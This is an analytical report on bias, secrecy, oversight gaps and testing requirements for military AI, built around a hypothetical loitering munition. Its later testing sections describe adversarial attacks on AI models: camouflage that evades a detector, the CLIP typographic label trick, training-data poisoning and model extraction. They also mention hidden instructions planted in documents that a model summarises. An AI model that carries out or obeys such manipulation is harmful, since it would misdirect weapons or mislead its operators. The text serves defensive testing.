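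The most detailed recent treatment is *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It defines bias as an unintentional inclination towards or against certain people that is "systemic and unfair". The definition excludes a munition's selection of enemy tanks over other targets, because that is deliberate and justified. The British Ministry of Defence's directive is broader, since it also requires teams to consider the ethical harms of intentional bias.

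SIPRI describes how bias can lead a system to misidentify civilians as targets. If its training data associate the enemy with groups of armed young men, it may flag a hunting party or a wedding where guests fire into the air. A system that links prepaid phones to fighters in one region may misidentify civilians in another region where everyone uses them. It may also classify a disabled person's shouting, or failure to respond, as hostile.

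The other danger is that the system fails to detect civilians at all. A model trained on data without wheelchairs may not detect a person using one. The commander then underestimates the expected harm, and even a careful proportionality judgement goes wrong. The omission can get worse during a war. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in a conflict, so prewar data will understate it.

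An average can hide both problems. Suppose 100 of the 980 civilian vehicles are old army-surplus trucks driven by farmers in one district. If 35 of the model's 49 mistakes fall on those trucks, their drivers face an error rate of 35%, compared with about 1.6% for everyone else, while the overall rate is still 5%. Comparing error rates by race or gender in the test data would not reveal this, because the images show only the trucks, not the drivers. Testers would have to compare error rates by vehicle type and district, and then find out who drives which vehicles.

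A sensible requirement would cap the error rate for the worst-affected group that testers can identify, rather than only require equal rates across groups. Equal rates might satisfy a lender, but a munition with a 35% error rate for every group of civilians would be fair and still much worse than one with unequal but much lower rates.

IHL has no explicit rule on biased software. It prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. That rule clearly covers people in a state's hands, such as prisoners, but whether it also covers targeting is unsettled. Bruun and Bo (2025), in their SIPRI report *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, see the greatest legal risk in the duty to take precautions. They explain that a breach of this duty doesn't require intent, since a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be enough.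 That is another reason to count unintended wrongs too. It also gives ministries a reason to test for bias, because an army that never looked for an obvious problem will struggle to argue that it took constant care.

The proposed remedies have drawbacks. Collecting data that represent the local population better may require more surveillance of that population, and operators may not have time to watch for bias during a battle. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted preferred to limit the weapons much as the ICRC proposes, and also to rule out autonomous attacks in populated areas. A munition that attacks only armoured vehicles in open country would avoid many of these problems, though it could still mistake army-surplus trucks in civilian use for military vehicles.

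SIPRI's findings come from existing literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. These sources are good evidence that these errors can happen and of how the law would treat them, but not of how often they happen with any particular weapon.

### Evidence that a repair works

The ministry could test the British distinction between harmful and military effects fairly easily by giving the same ten project descriptions to several independent teams and checking whether they sort the effects the same way. Agreement about tank crews would prove little, so the informative cases are the farmer beside the tank and the vehicle that the model has misclassified. If teams disagree about those, the resulting risk ratings depend on who did the assessment.

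To test legal review, the ministry could mix flawed proposals with real ones, such as a munition that cannot hold fire when someone surrenders. A good test would be a case from SIPRI's workshop, in which a munition attacks people but holds fire if it detects arms raised above the head. A hurried reviewer might approve it because it has a safeguard. Several experts pointed out that people signal surrender differently in different cultures, and training data contain few examples because surrender is rare. The ministry could also give half of the reviewers the supplier's accuracy figure and the other half the separate error rates, to see whether the separate rates change their decisions.

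Counting harm to protected people requires evidence from real use. Before fielding the munition, the army would record how many civilian vehicles it expects to hit per 1,000 launches, in which terrain and among which groups. Afterwards, investigators would check a random sample of attacks, including some that drew no complaint, because some victims' families have no way to complain. If the army predicted two mistaken attacks per 1,000 launches and the sample suggests ten, either the tests were unrealistic or troops are using the munition outside the conditions it was tested for. The ministry would have grounds to restrict the munition until it knows the cause.

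## Can secret programmes be checked?

Checking whether the loitering munition hits more civilian vehicles than the army predicted requires the test results, the launch records and the video of each attack, nearly all of which are secret. People the maker didn't choose, such as customers, journalists, academics and rival firms, do much of the checking of a civilian product. A defence ministry has to replace these outside checks, and American audits show how easily the replacements lapse.

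### What classification takes away

NIST asks organisations to consult the people an AI system may affect and to give them a way to report problems. If a bank's model rejects too many borrowers from one district, the bank will probably hear about it. The farmers whom the munition might mistake for a tank crew live in a country that the army may not have named as a possible battlefield, so asking them would disclose the plan. Feedback would be difficult to get even without secrecy, because people killed by mistake cannot report it. The army could still ask aid organisations or former residents of the region what farmers there drive, which would disclose very little.

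Published documentation is harder to replace. A report that the munition misses tanks under netting beyond 800 metres helps a tester, but an enemy who read it would know to buy netting. The army therefore has a good reason to keep error rates secret, but a much weaker one to hide whether a legal review took place or how many of its AI weapons have no monitoring plan.

Ministries do hide some of this routine information. In the public version of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence replaced direct references to its internal rules with the words "extant internal policy". The ministry says this does not materially affect the content, but outsiders cannot check. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's internal inventory left out classified activities.

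Secrecy also slows learning from accidents. NIST wants organisations to share information about incidents and errors so that one firm can avoid another's mistake. Suppose a brigade discovers that a munition attacks tractors when its camera is muddy. The brigade's report would contain a place, a date and a sensor weakness, so the army would classify it. Another service that bought the same model might never see the report, and the engineers who could fix the fault might lack clearance. The army could remove the place and date and send the technical part to every cleared user and developer of the model. Britain's responsible AI senior officers suggest a channel for this in their 2025 report. Working-level officers in military units would report AI incidents, much as units already report safety mishaps (Ministry of Defence).

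### Secret data makes a secret model

Under paragraph 168 of JSP 936, a model is classified at least as highly as its training data. This is technically sound because models can memorise parts of that data, and someone who obtained the munition's model might be able to work out which vehicles the army had photographed.

But under this rule, if the software firm trains its model on a million public photographs and the army then adds 2,000 secret drone images, the whole model becomes secret. Academics may have spent months testing the public version, but their results no longer describe the weapon, and they can't repeat the tests on the secret version. Outsiders could go on attacking the public version while cleared testers measure how the secret one differs, which would keep some of the benefit of outside testing. If the academics find that a printed pattern fools the public model, the cleared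 testers should try it on the secret one.

The tools for checking a model have to be available on the secret network where it runs, and sometimes they aren't. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) describes a GAO survey in which the Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A project on an ordinary network can download most of the tools in the RAI Toolkit, but on a classified network somebody has to inspect, approve and install each one first. That is tedious, but much easier than publishing secret test results.

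In the same survey, the Air Force complained that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. Security clearance doesn't solve this, because even a general with the highest clearance can't read a firm's training records unless the contract gives the government access to them. A secret weapon built on a proprietary model is therefore subject to both classification and commercial secrecy, but ministries tend to discuss only classification, which they control.

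### Certification by cleared auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 certification might be less hindered by classification than other forms of outside scrutiny. The auditor examines how a company manages AI by interviewing staff, reading policies and checking a sample of projects against them. An auditor with clearance can do all of that inside a secret facility. The public loses little, because even when nothing is classified, the findings normally stay between the company and the certifier, and outsiders see only the certificate.

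ISO/IEC 27006, which sets rules for information security certifiers, requires a client to say in advance which records the auditors may not see. The certifier then decides whether it can do a proper audit without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the client arranges access. A similar rule would work for AI, and it would stop a certifier from approving a defence contractor based only on its unclassified paperwork.

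The practical obstacles are finding suitable auditors and making sure the certificate covers the secret work. A national accreditation body checks the certifiers, sometimes by watching an audit, so its assessors would need clearance too. Few people have clearance and also know how to audit AI, and many of them have probably worked for the ministry or its suppliers. A company may also certify only part of its business. If the munition's software firm certified its civilian office but not its secret workshop, it could truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and a buyer would have to read the statement of scope to notice the omission.

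It is unclear whether any certifier has audited a classified AI programme in this way. Even if one did, the certificate would cover only the firm's management, so the ministry would still need somebody to test the munition.

### Reviewers inside the government

The simplest alternative to outside reviewers is to use people who already have clearance, and Japan's defense ministry relies mainly on its own staff. These reviewers can see everything, but they often report to the same superior as the team whose project they are reviewing.

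An inspector general is a stronger check. The Pentagon's inspector general sits inside the department but also reports to Congress. The defense secretary may block an audit to protect national security, but Congress must then be told, so there is at least a record that the audit was blocked. DoD OIG's 2025 *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* governance and acquisition process was published with redactions. The public version still shows that the inspector general made a two-part recommendation, closed one part after verifying the correction, and got management's agreement to act on the other.

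Britain also has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up by the Ministry of Defence in 2021, which brings in people from universities, industry and civil society. It has reviewed draft policy and real cases, and the ministry publishes its minutes. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), the minutes of a May 2024 meeting, records a warning that ethical risk assessments under JSP 936 should not become a tick-box exercise. Officials also asked for advice on urgent purchases of AI equipment, where there may be little time for testing. The discussion sensibly concluded that it would be "questionable" to trade robustness and reliability for speed.

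But the panel advises on policy and doesn't approve weapons. It had met ten times by October 2025, or two to three times a year, far too seldom to examine individual projects. The outside members who attended in May 2024 included an engineer from BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms manufacturer, while the director of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, sent apologies. The ministry had discussed publishing a list of members' conflicts of interest but had not yet compiled it. An industry engineer is useful on such a panel, and publishing the list would make his advice easier to trust.

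### Legislatures and state auditors

Legislatures have more power than a panel because they can refuse funding. Committees of the US Congress hold closed hearings and vote on the budgets of secret programmes. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee has a statutory process for obtaining classified information about the intelligence agencies, but the Commons Defence Committee has no equivalent for weapons. In both countries, a legislator who learns something alarming in a closed session usually can't tell the voters. Few legislators could interpret a table of error rates without help.

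Government auditors provide some of that help. GAO has cleared staff, answers to Congress and publishes what it can. Its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines four of the Pentagon's AI purchases in depth. GAO chose them by working with officials from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities, which no journalist could have done.

An auditor also doesn't need to examine every use of AI. Suppose 19 of the Pentagon's 378 known uses, or 5%, had not undergone a required check. A random sample of 10 would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 would have about a 97% chance. The auditor could then publish the number of missed checks without naming any project or revealing anything about the munition's camera to the enemy.

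GAO hasn't done this for responsible AI. Its October 2026 audit covered ten projects, one from each of ten Pentagon organisations, and it did not choose them at random. The list of 378 projects may also be incomplete, since officials thought the true total was probably higher (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026)), and a sample drawn from it would miss any unlisted project.

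### The GAO audit of October 2026

The audit's findings on organisation are quite bad. In 2022 the Pentagon wrote an implementation plan for responsible AI with 64 tasks, and by April 2026 its own records showed 29 of them unfinished. That is a lot to have left after four years, though the figure is hard to interpret alone because the tasks vary so much. According to GAO, one of the first tasks the organisations finished was naming or hiring people to lead the work, which is much easier than building a test for target recognition.

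The Responsible AI Working Council, the permanent group through which Pentagon organisations coordinate work on responsible AI, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO, which runs the programme, blamed other priorities, including more guidance work on a generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

Officials from four organisations told GAO that during the lapse they ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for instance, had difficulty getting examples of good practice from other organisations while it was setting up its own oversight. The council has since resumed its meetings, but it still has no charter setting out roles or how often it must meet, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

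A 2023 memorandum authorised ten responsible AI posts at CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Seven were still vacant in February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill them during the restructuring that followed CDAO's move to the research and engineering branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) notes that the memorandum ordering that move gave its purpose as carrying out a White House instruction to drive AI adoption.

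The ten projects show how far the guidance had reached the people building things:

| What GAO asked about | Answers from the ten organisations |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | Nine had set them up or started to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | Seven had taken steps |
| Project requirements that match the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | Four said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven said yes; three did not know |
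| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |

The organisations did best at setting up committees and worse at changing the projects themselves. If a munition's developers aren't required to, say, trace errors back to training data, a committee won't give them a reason to build that function. The three "did not know" answers may be the most worrying, because the army would need monitoring to notice if the munition started attacking tractors after the software firm retrained its model.

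GAO's sample was small. Even if it had drawn the ten projects at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of all Pentagon AI projects. The ten also differed a lot. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes that they included systems for target recognition and counter-camouflage, while others involved AI agents. The totals don't distinguish between types of project. A project that drafts reports may reasonably have identified no operational risks, but it would be alarming if a target recognition project had identified none.

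The survey closed in August 2025, five months before the Pentagon's new strategy made speed the top priority. The strategy therefore can't have caused the gaps in these projects, although it may have widened them since. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem, but has set no date for either.

### The British officers' report on themselves

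Britain's nearest equivalent is *Laying the Groundwork*, an October 2025 report that summarises annual statements from 17 defence organisations, including the army, the navy and the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. The Ministry of Defence describes its progress on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". The most significant challenge in all the statements was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff. Organisations also said they urgently need more consistent contract terms. The report warns that organisations with little experience of AI may duplicate each other's work or fail to judge what suppliers offer them.

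The ministry deserves credit for publishing this. An organisation that only wanted to look good would probably have left out the staff shortage, and GAO's finding that the Pentagon also had unfilled posts makes the admission easier to believe.

The favourable claims deserve less weight because the people making them were assessing their own organisations. The ministry says that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity" but gives no figures to check this against. The report doesn't state how many projects went through an ethical risk assessment, how many went to ministers, or whether anyone stopped a project. It ends with a call for the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list them.

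JSP 936 requires auditable evidence behind each statement, so an outsider with security clearance would have something to check. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, could compare five of the 17 statements with the evidence. It could then report how many the evidence supported, without describing any weapon. The senior officers themselves accept that defence needs external challenge to avoid blind spots and complacency.

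### The same faults in civilian organisations

The best evidence that secrecy is not the only cause of these problems comes from organisations that are much less secretive.

GAO's April 2026 review covered 13 AI purchases, four by the Pentagon and nine by three civil agencies (Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government). The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. The White House budget office wants agencies to share these lessons in an online repository, but officials at all four said they weren't ready to because their own policies didn't require them to collect any (GAO).

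Officials who buy software for veterans' hospitals have far fewer secrets to protect than those who buy munitions, yet neither group was recording what went wrong, because no rule required it. All four agencies have agreed to add one. Secrecy will matter more when agencies share these records. The Pentagon can't put a weapon's weaknesses in a repository that civil agencies use, so it will need either a classified repository or a practice of publishing the contract clause while leaving out details of the weapon.

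In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) looked for the point at which the NIST AI RMF fails in consumer lending. They had a language model play four people at a lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. Each character dealt with two products, a conventional model that scores loan risk and an AI assistant that helps staff decide on loans. For each product, the character faced three problems: a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an unexplained gap in lending to a protected group, and staff who gradually came to rely on the AI too much. They collected five answers for each of the 24 combinations, and a language model then scored all 120.

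One score measured whether work under the framework could move through the organisation. It had four components: whether the character turned NIST's language into a task for that job, worked out who was responsible for what, gave people at other levels information they could use, and reached somebody with the authority to act. The score was the lowest of the four, so an excellent analysis that never reached a decision maker scored badly. Another score measured whether the framework fitted the system as people actually used it, including their habits and supervision as well as the software.

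The characters had little trouble with the first component, understanding their jobs and turning the framework into suitable local tasks. They had more difficulty later, when the work had to reach someone with authority and come back as a correction. How well that went depended strongly on the character's role. The framework also fitted the conventional model better than the assistant, whose risks came partly from how staff relied on it. Answers showed a plausible reduction in risk only when the work was useful to the organisation and the framework fully fitted the system, and not always then.

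This is a useful hypothesis about real organisations but weak evidence about them. Simons and Broniatowski say they did not set out to predict how real people would behave. All 120 answers came from one language model, so they are less independent than answers from 120 lenders would be. The finding that local tasks were easy is probably the least transferable, because a language model has the framework in front of it and, unlike real staff, never has a deadline or a sick colleague. GAO found that three of ten respondents could not say whether anyone would monitor a system.

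The finding about authority seems more likely to apply to defence, because classification creates more points at which evidence can fail to reach someone who can act on it. Suppose a tester discovers that the munition's model fails in dust. A tester at a bank who found a comparable fault could email the evidence to an executive that afternoon. In a secret programme, the executive may have no access to the project, the supplier's engineer may have no access to the test range, and the message that gets through may be a single line such as "performance degraded in some conditions", which would give nobody a reason to suspend launches. Programmes could reduce this problem by deciding at the start which official can stop the weapon and clearing that person to see the raw results.

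### Faults of the framework and faults of staffing

A rough way to separate the causes is to imagine that CDAO filled all ten posts tomorrow and ask which problems would remain.

| Problem | Would a full staff solve it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The council stopped meeting | Mostly | A charter with a minimum number of meetings |
| Projects have no requirements that match the tenets | Partly, since specialists could help write them | A rule that no project gets approval without them |
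| Responsible AI tools are missing on classified networks | Partly, since somebody has to install them | Security approval for each tool |
| Suppliers' models are opaque | No | Rights of access in the first contract |
| Nobody collects lessons from purchases | No | A policy that requires it |

Only the last three rows have much to do with information that people can't get or don't keep, and classification is the main cause of just one of them. The empty posts explain part of the rest, and the Pentagon has had trouble measuring that problem. GAO had earlier told it to set a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and by September 2025 it had sent GAO no further update.

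The framework, however, bears some of the responsibility for the staff shortage. Because the RAI Toolkit is voluntary, leaving its office mostly empty delays nobody. If the munition could not go to the troops without a signature from that office, the programme manager would keep complaining about the vacancies. A compulsory signature wouldn't guarantee enough staff, since leaders who want speed can cut the office or waive the rule, but they would have to do so openly enough for an auditor to notice. At present they only have to leave seven posts unfilled.

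## How testing requirements change

A tester with full access and the authority to stop launches still needs tests that predict what the loitering munition will do in a war. The software firm will bring results from years of work on civilian images, and the army will want to reuse them because field trials are slow and expensive. The army can reuse most of the firm's test methods, but the results apply only as far as wartime conditions resemble the test conditions, and the enemy has good reason to make them different.

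### How many trials are enough

One kind of mistake is for the munition to examine a civilian vehicle and attack it. If this happens with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below some limit need enough trials that a munition exactly at the limit would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes.

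Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the limit. An army that launched 1,000 munitions a month would need 250 years to collect three million results.

These figures apply only if the system makes no mistakes during testing. If it makes one, testers need 473 trials to support the same claim of an error rate below 1%, and if it makes two, they need 628. Testers should set the number of permitted mistakes in advance, because a team that keeps adding trials until the results look good will eventually pass a bad weapon.

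Even a munition with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. A supplier therefore needs either a munition much better than the contract requires or a buyer willing to pay for a longer test.

The trials must also be independent. A firm could photograph ten tractors 30 times each and report 300 trials. But a model that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably do so in most photographs of that tractor. If half the variation in the model's mistakes comes from which tractor it is looking at, the 300 photographs are worth about 19 independent trials. A perfect score would then show only that the error rate is below about 15%.

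An average over all conditions may hide a dangerous one, so the army might want its 1% limit to hold separately for each combination of three kinds of light and four kinds of weather. Those 12 combinations would require 3,588 trials. Most of the trials don't need an explosion, since a crewed aircraft can carry the camera and model over a test range while a computer records which vehicles the munition would have attacked.

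### What carries over from civilian testing

Careful developers don't test a model on data it has learned from. The Ministry of Defence makes this compulsory in JSP 936, which requires three separate sets of data. Developers use training data to teach the model and test data to judge when it has learned enough. A separate team uses verification data to check the model independently.

The separate team is worth paying for because developers who retake the same test can pass it by luck. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 299 images. If the firm tests 20 versions that have this same error rate but make unrelated mistakes, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64%. A firm that retrains every two or three weeks would reach 20 versions in about a year. The army should therefore keep its verification images away from the firm and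 replace them regularly.

The British directive also recommends collecting verification data separately where possible instead of holding back part of the training set, because the held-back part would come from the same cameras and places and perhaps even show the same vehicles. Training data should come from sensors like those on the finished system, which rules out more civilian evidence than one might expect. For example, a million photographs from roadside cameras are weak evidence of how a model performs on thermal images taken from above.

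Where the sensor and conditions do match, the civilian results can save a lot of testing. Suppose the firm has shown an error rate of 0.5% in daylight on ordinary roads, and the army expects 60% of the munition's encounters with civilian vehicles to happen there. Errors there would account for 0.3 percentage points of the army's 1% limit. That leaves 0.7 points for the other 40% of encounters, so the error rate in the untested conditions can be as high as 1.75%. Showing that takes 170 error-free trials instead of 299, though they will be the more difficult ones, at night and among ruins.

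Civilian evidence is probably most useful for recognising civilian vehicles. The firm may have millions of images of buses and tractors, but it will have far fewer of enemy armour, which crews try to hide. War also changes civilian traffic, as families flee with mattresses on their car roofs and farmers drive damaged trucks.

Before anyone reuses an existing model, the British official responsible for the risk must have enough information about the model's assumptions, known errors and operational design domain.

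Accuracy is only one of the nine measures that the Japanese guideline takes from CDAO. The Ministry of Defense gives only short labels for them, but it isn't hard to work out what each would mean for the munition:

| CDAO's measure | What a civilian supplier may already have | What the munition still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Error rates in ordinary traffic | Separate error rates for military and civilian vehicles near fighting |
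| Bias | Checks on how it selected its images | Checks for missing vehicles, such as army-surplus trucks on farms |
| Representativeness | Images from places where its customers work | Images from the likely battlefield |
| Robustness | Tests with rain, blur and glare | Attacks by people who want to fool the model |
| Uncertainty | Confidence scores that match ordinary results | Scores that drop when the model sees something strange |
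| Resilience | Recovery from a software crash | Recovery after jamming or damage |
| Latency | Speed on the firm's own computers | Speed on a small processor during a dive |
| Explainability | Displays for engineers | A display that an operator can read in seconds |
| Drift | Alarms when customers' images change | Alarms that still work when the enemy causes the change |

The list contains no pass marks, so a ministry that adopts it still has to choose its own limits.

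### Retesting and drift

Retraining can damage a model's existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The munition's new version might recognise repainted tanks but start confusing buses with troop carriers. British teams must therefore test both old and new behaviour after an update. They must also show that performance holds up after a substantial change to the host system, such as a new processor, even if the model stays the same.

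Civilian software firms routinely check that each new version still handles what earlier versions could. This is one of the easiest practices to transfer to defense procurement, because a computer can run thousands of stored images through each new version overnight at almost no cost. The stored images need regular additions, or the model will keep passing a test that no longer reflects current combat conditions.

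Between updates, the army has to notice when operating conditions have changed. The British directive requires monitoring of both the environment and the AI's performance. Software can compare incoming images with the training data and flag differences, but only an investigation of real attacks can show whether those differences have caused more mistakes.

If investigators can establish which attacks were mistakes, even a modest sample helps. Suppose they examine 100 attacks at a time and start an inquiry whenever four or more were mistakes. With a true mistake rate of 1%, they would raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the rate had risen to 5%, they would detect the increase about 74% of the time. At 1,000 launches a month, 100 attacks take about three days, but the investigation will take much longer. Unless the army restricts the munition in the meantime, it may hit dozens more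 civilian vehicles.

### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The trial numbers above apply only if the munition meets the same mix of conditions in battle as in testing, and an enemy will deliberately change that mix. Suppose an unusual pattern of stripes makes the munition ignore a tank, and one tank in 10,000 happens to have it. A test with 2,995 randomly chosen tanks has a 74% chance of never including one. The flaw hardly matters while the pattern is that rare. But if the enemy discovers it and paints the stripes on every tank, the munition becomes useless, regardless of its test results.

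Testers have to look for such a flaw the way an enemy would, using paint, netting, decoys, heat sources and, ideally, a copy of the model, because running more random trials is a poor way to find it.

A change of viewpoint can make a target-recognition system fail, even without enemy interference. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (2021), by Patrick Tucker of Defense One, describes an experimental American system that did well at finding a single missile in images from one sensor at a slanting angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from a different sensor, looking almost straight down, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A munition that holds fire only when its confidence is low would have attacked most of the wrong objects.

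Weather can also make a system less accurate. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but they still show why a single average is of little use to a commander who has to fight in winter.

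Deliberately deceiving an AI system can be simple. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a trial in which engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected from a distance, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

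The Marines evaded the system in all eight attempts. Although the sample is small, this result would have had only a 4% chance if the system had caught a third of such tricks. The engineers had six days of data on how people walk, but the Marines moved in other ways, such as somersaulting. A civilian test would probably not have included this, because pedestrians don't approach delivery robots that way.

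Attackers may also act long before the battle. One of the tools in the Japanese appendix simulates four kinds of attack on a model:

- *Evasion* means fooling the finished model, for instance with painted stripes.
- *Poisoning* means planting misleading images in the training data.
- *Extraction* means copying the model, perhaps by querying it many times.
- *Inference* means working out what was in the training data.

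Civilian firms face all four, and their security staff can reuse much of what they know. The difference is the attacker's budget. An army that is losing a tank every hour will keep trying past the point where a fraudster would give up because the attack costs more than it earns.

A failure rate cannot summarise an adversarial test, because the result depends on how hard the testers tried. Testers would be more useful if they reported their effort, for example that five people with a copy of the model took three weeks to find two patterns that hid a tank. A commander could then estimate how long the weapon will stay effective once the enemy captures one. If the estimate is three weeks and retraining takes two months, the weapon will be out of date for much of the war.

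### Failing safe or carrying on

Civilian test evidence mostly describes performance inside the ODD. The British directive also requires teams to demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside it.

Whether a system should fail safe or carry on after a fault depends on what happens if it stops. A loitering munition can usually break off, fly away from people and crash in a field, and the army loses one drone. If a gun defending a ship against incoming missiles stops, the crew may die. Testers therefore have to show that the munition reliably breaks off its attack and that the gun still works tolerably with a damaged radar.

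As with the delivery robot, an enemy can exploit a cautious design. If a strange pattern makes the munition break off its attack, the enemy will soon put that pattern on every tank. But a less cautious munition will attack more tractors with unfamiliar machinery. Testers should therefore measure how often the munition abandons a real tank and how often it attacks something unfamiliar, at several levels of caution, so that commanders can see how many more tanks escape when the munition is more cautious.

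### What simulation can replace

Simulation is the obvious way to meet a requirement for thousands of trials. A computer can fly the munition over a virtual village millions of times, in different light and with children in the road, which would be too dangerous to stage on a test range. It can also repeat one encounter, adding a little dust each time until the munition's AI model fails, which shows engineers which conditions to investigate.

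But three million simulated flights without a mistake show only that the munition is safe in the simulator. If the programmers forgot that mud sticks to the lens, those flights didn't test the model with a muddy lens. Artificial images cause a subtler problem, because a model may rely on details that people don't notice. For example, if a virtual tank's edges are slightly too sharp, the model may learn to recognise sharp edges instead of tanks, even though the image looks perfect to an engineer. The Ministry of Defence therefore warns developers to check synthetic data from the AI's point of view.

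Testers can measure the gap between the simulator and the range by running the same encounters in both. If the simulator predicts that the munition will miss 2% of tanks in dust, but the munition misses 14 of 200 on the range, the true rate is probably between 4% and 11%. The simulator is then wrong about dust, and the army shouldn't trust its other results for dusty conditions until someone fixes it. If the results match in dust, rain and dusk, the army has some reason to trust the simulator for combinations it hasn't tried on the range, such as rain at dusk.

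Simulation can't replace an enemy's imagination, though, because a simulated enemy does only what programmers or another AI thought of. DARPA's system would have scored well in a simulator that didn't include somersaulting Marines.

### Trials with troops

Neither a civilian test report nor a simulator shows what tired soldiers will do with the munition. If the model mistakes 100 civilian vehicles for targets and the operator rejects 90 of these false alarms, ten vehicles are in danger. If he rejects only half, because he has been awake for 30 hours and the model is usually right, 50 are in danger, even though the model's error rate is the same.

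The Japanese guideline recommends involving future users from the concept stage, well before units try out the prototypes. The British directive requires users to take part in development and testing, including after a system is retrained. Retraining can change which errors a system makes. Operators who have learned that the old version confuses tractors with tanks will watch for tractors, and may not notice that the new version misidentifies buses.

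Such trials are small, because brigades have other work and soldiers get bored, so they can't establish an error rate as low as 0.1%. They are useful because they reveal behaviour that nobody had listed, such as operators approving every target once the queue gets long. A good trial would plant a few wrong targets among the real ones, without warning the operators, and count how many they reject.

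### What general-purpose models add

The munition's image model has a narrow job, but a general-purpose model that reads reports, looks at drone pictures and answers questions has no obvious boundary, so its ODD is hard to define. The British directive recommends evidence on how much of the ODD the tests cover, but nobody can calculate what share of all possible questions a test included.

These models also give an enemy new ways to manipulate them, because they respond to words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI tested the company's CLIP model, which was trained on pictures and captions together. Shown an apple, CLIP gave "Granny Smith", the correct variety, a probability of 85.6%. When the researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" 99.7%. Newer models may well resist this trick, but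 the army would have to test whether painting "school bus" on a tank's roof can still confuse the model it bought. Captured documents could also contain hidden instructions for the model that summarises them.

A model may also give different answers to the same question, so testers have to repeat questions as well as vary them. Its training data may have included public test images, which inflates its scores. The supplier may replace the model within months, and the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 calls for new releases to be in use within 30 days. That leaves time for automated tests but hardly any for trials with troops.

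The one advantage of general-purpose models is that they are trained on a far greater variety of objects than a specialised model, so they may recognise something the munition's own model was not trained on, such as a tractor under a tarpaulin. The army could keep much of that benefit by limiting the model to a few answers, such as "armoured vehicle", "other vehicle" and "unsure", so that testers can count its mistakes. Kapusta and colleagues mention strategies for bounding generative AI as one of the extra documents an assurance case may need.

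### Directive 3000.09 and the offices that test

The U.S. Department of Defense's most detailed public rules on testing autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive counts jamming, decoys and human error as causes of failure, along with faulty code. A munition that attacks a decoy has therefore failed, even if its software did what the maker promised. A civilian supplier would probably call that misuse by a third party.

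The same definition addresses a problem that civilian frameworks have with weapons. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still completing the mission, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging ...". However, the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic testing, whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy it. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. After the initial operational test, changes need enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. Depending on its design, a munition may also need a second kind of check.

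Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. If an operator picks each tank, the munition is semi-autonomous and can skip this review. If the operator only orders an attack on any armoured vehicle in an area, the munition is autonomous, because a general class of targets doesn't count as a specific target group. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases, but the waiver doesn't cover the tests.

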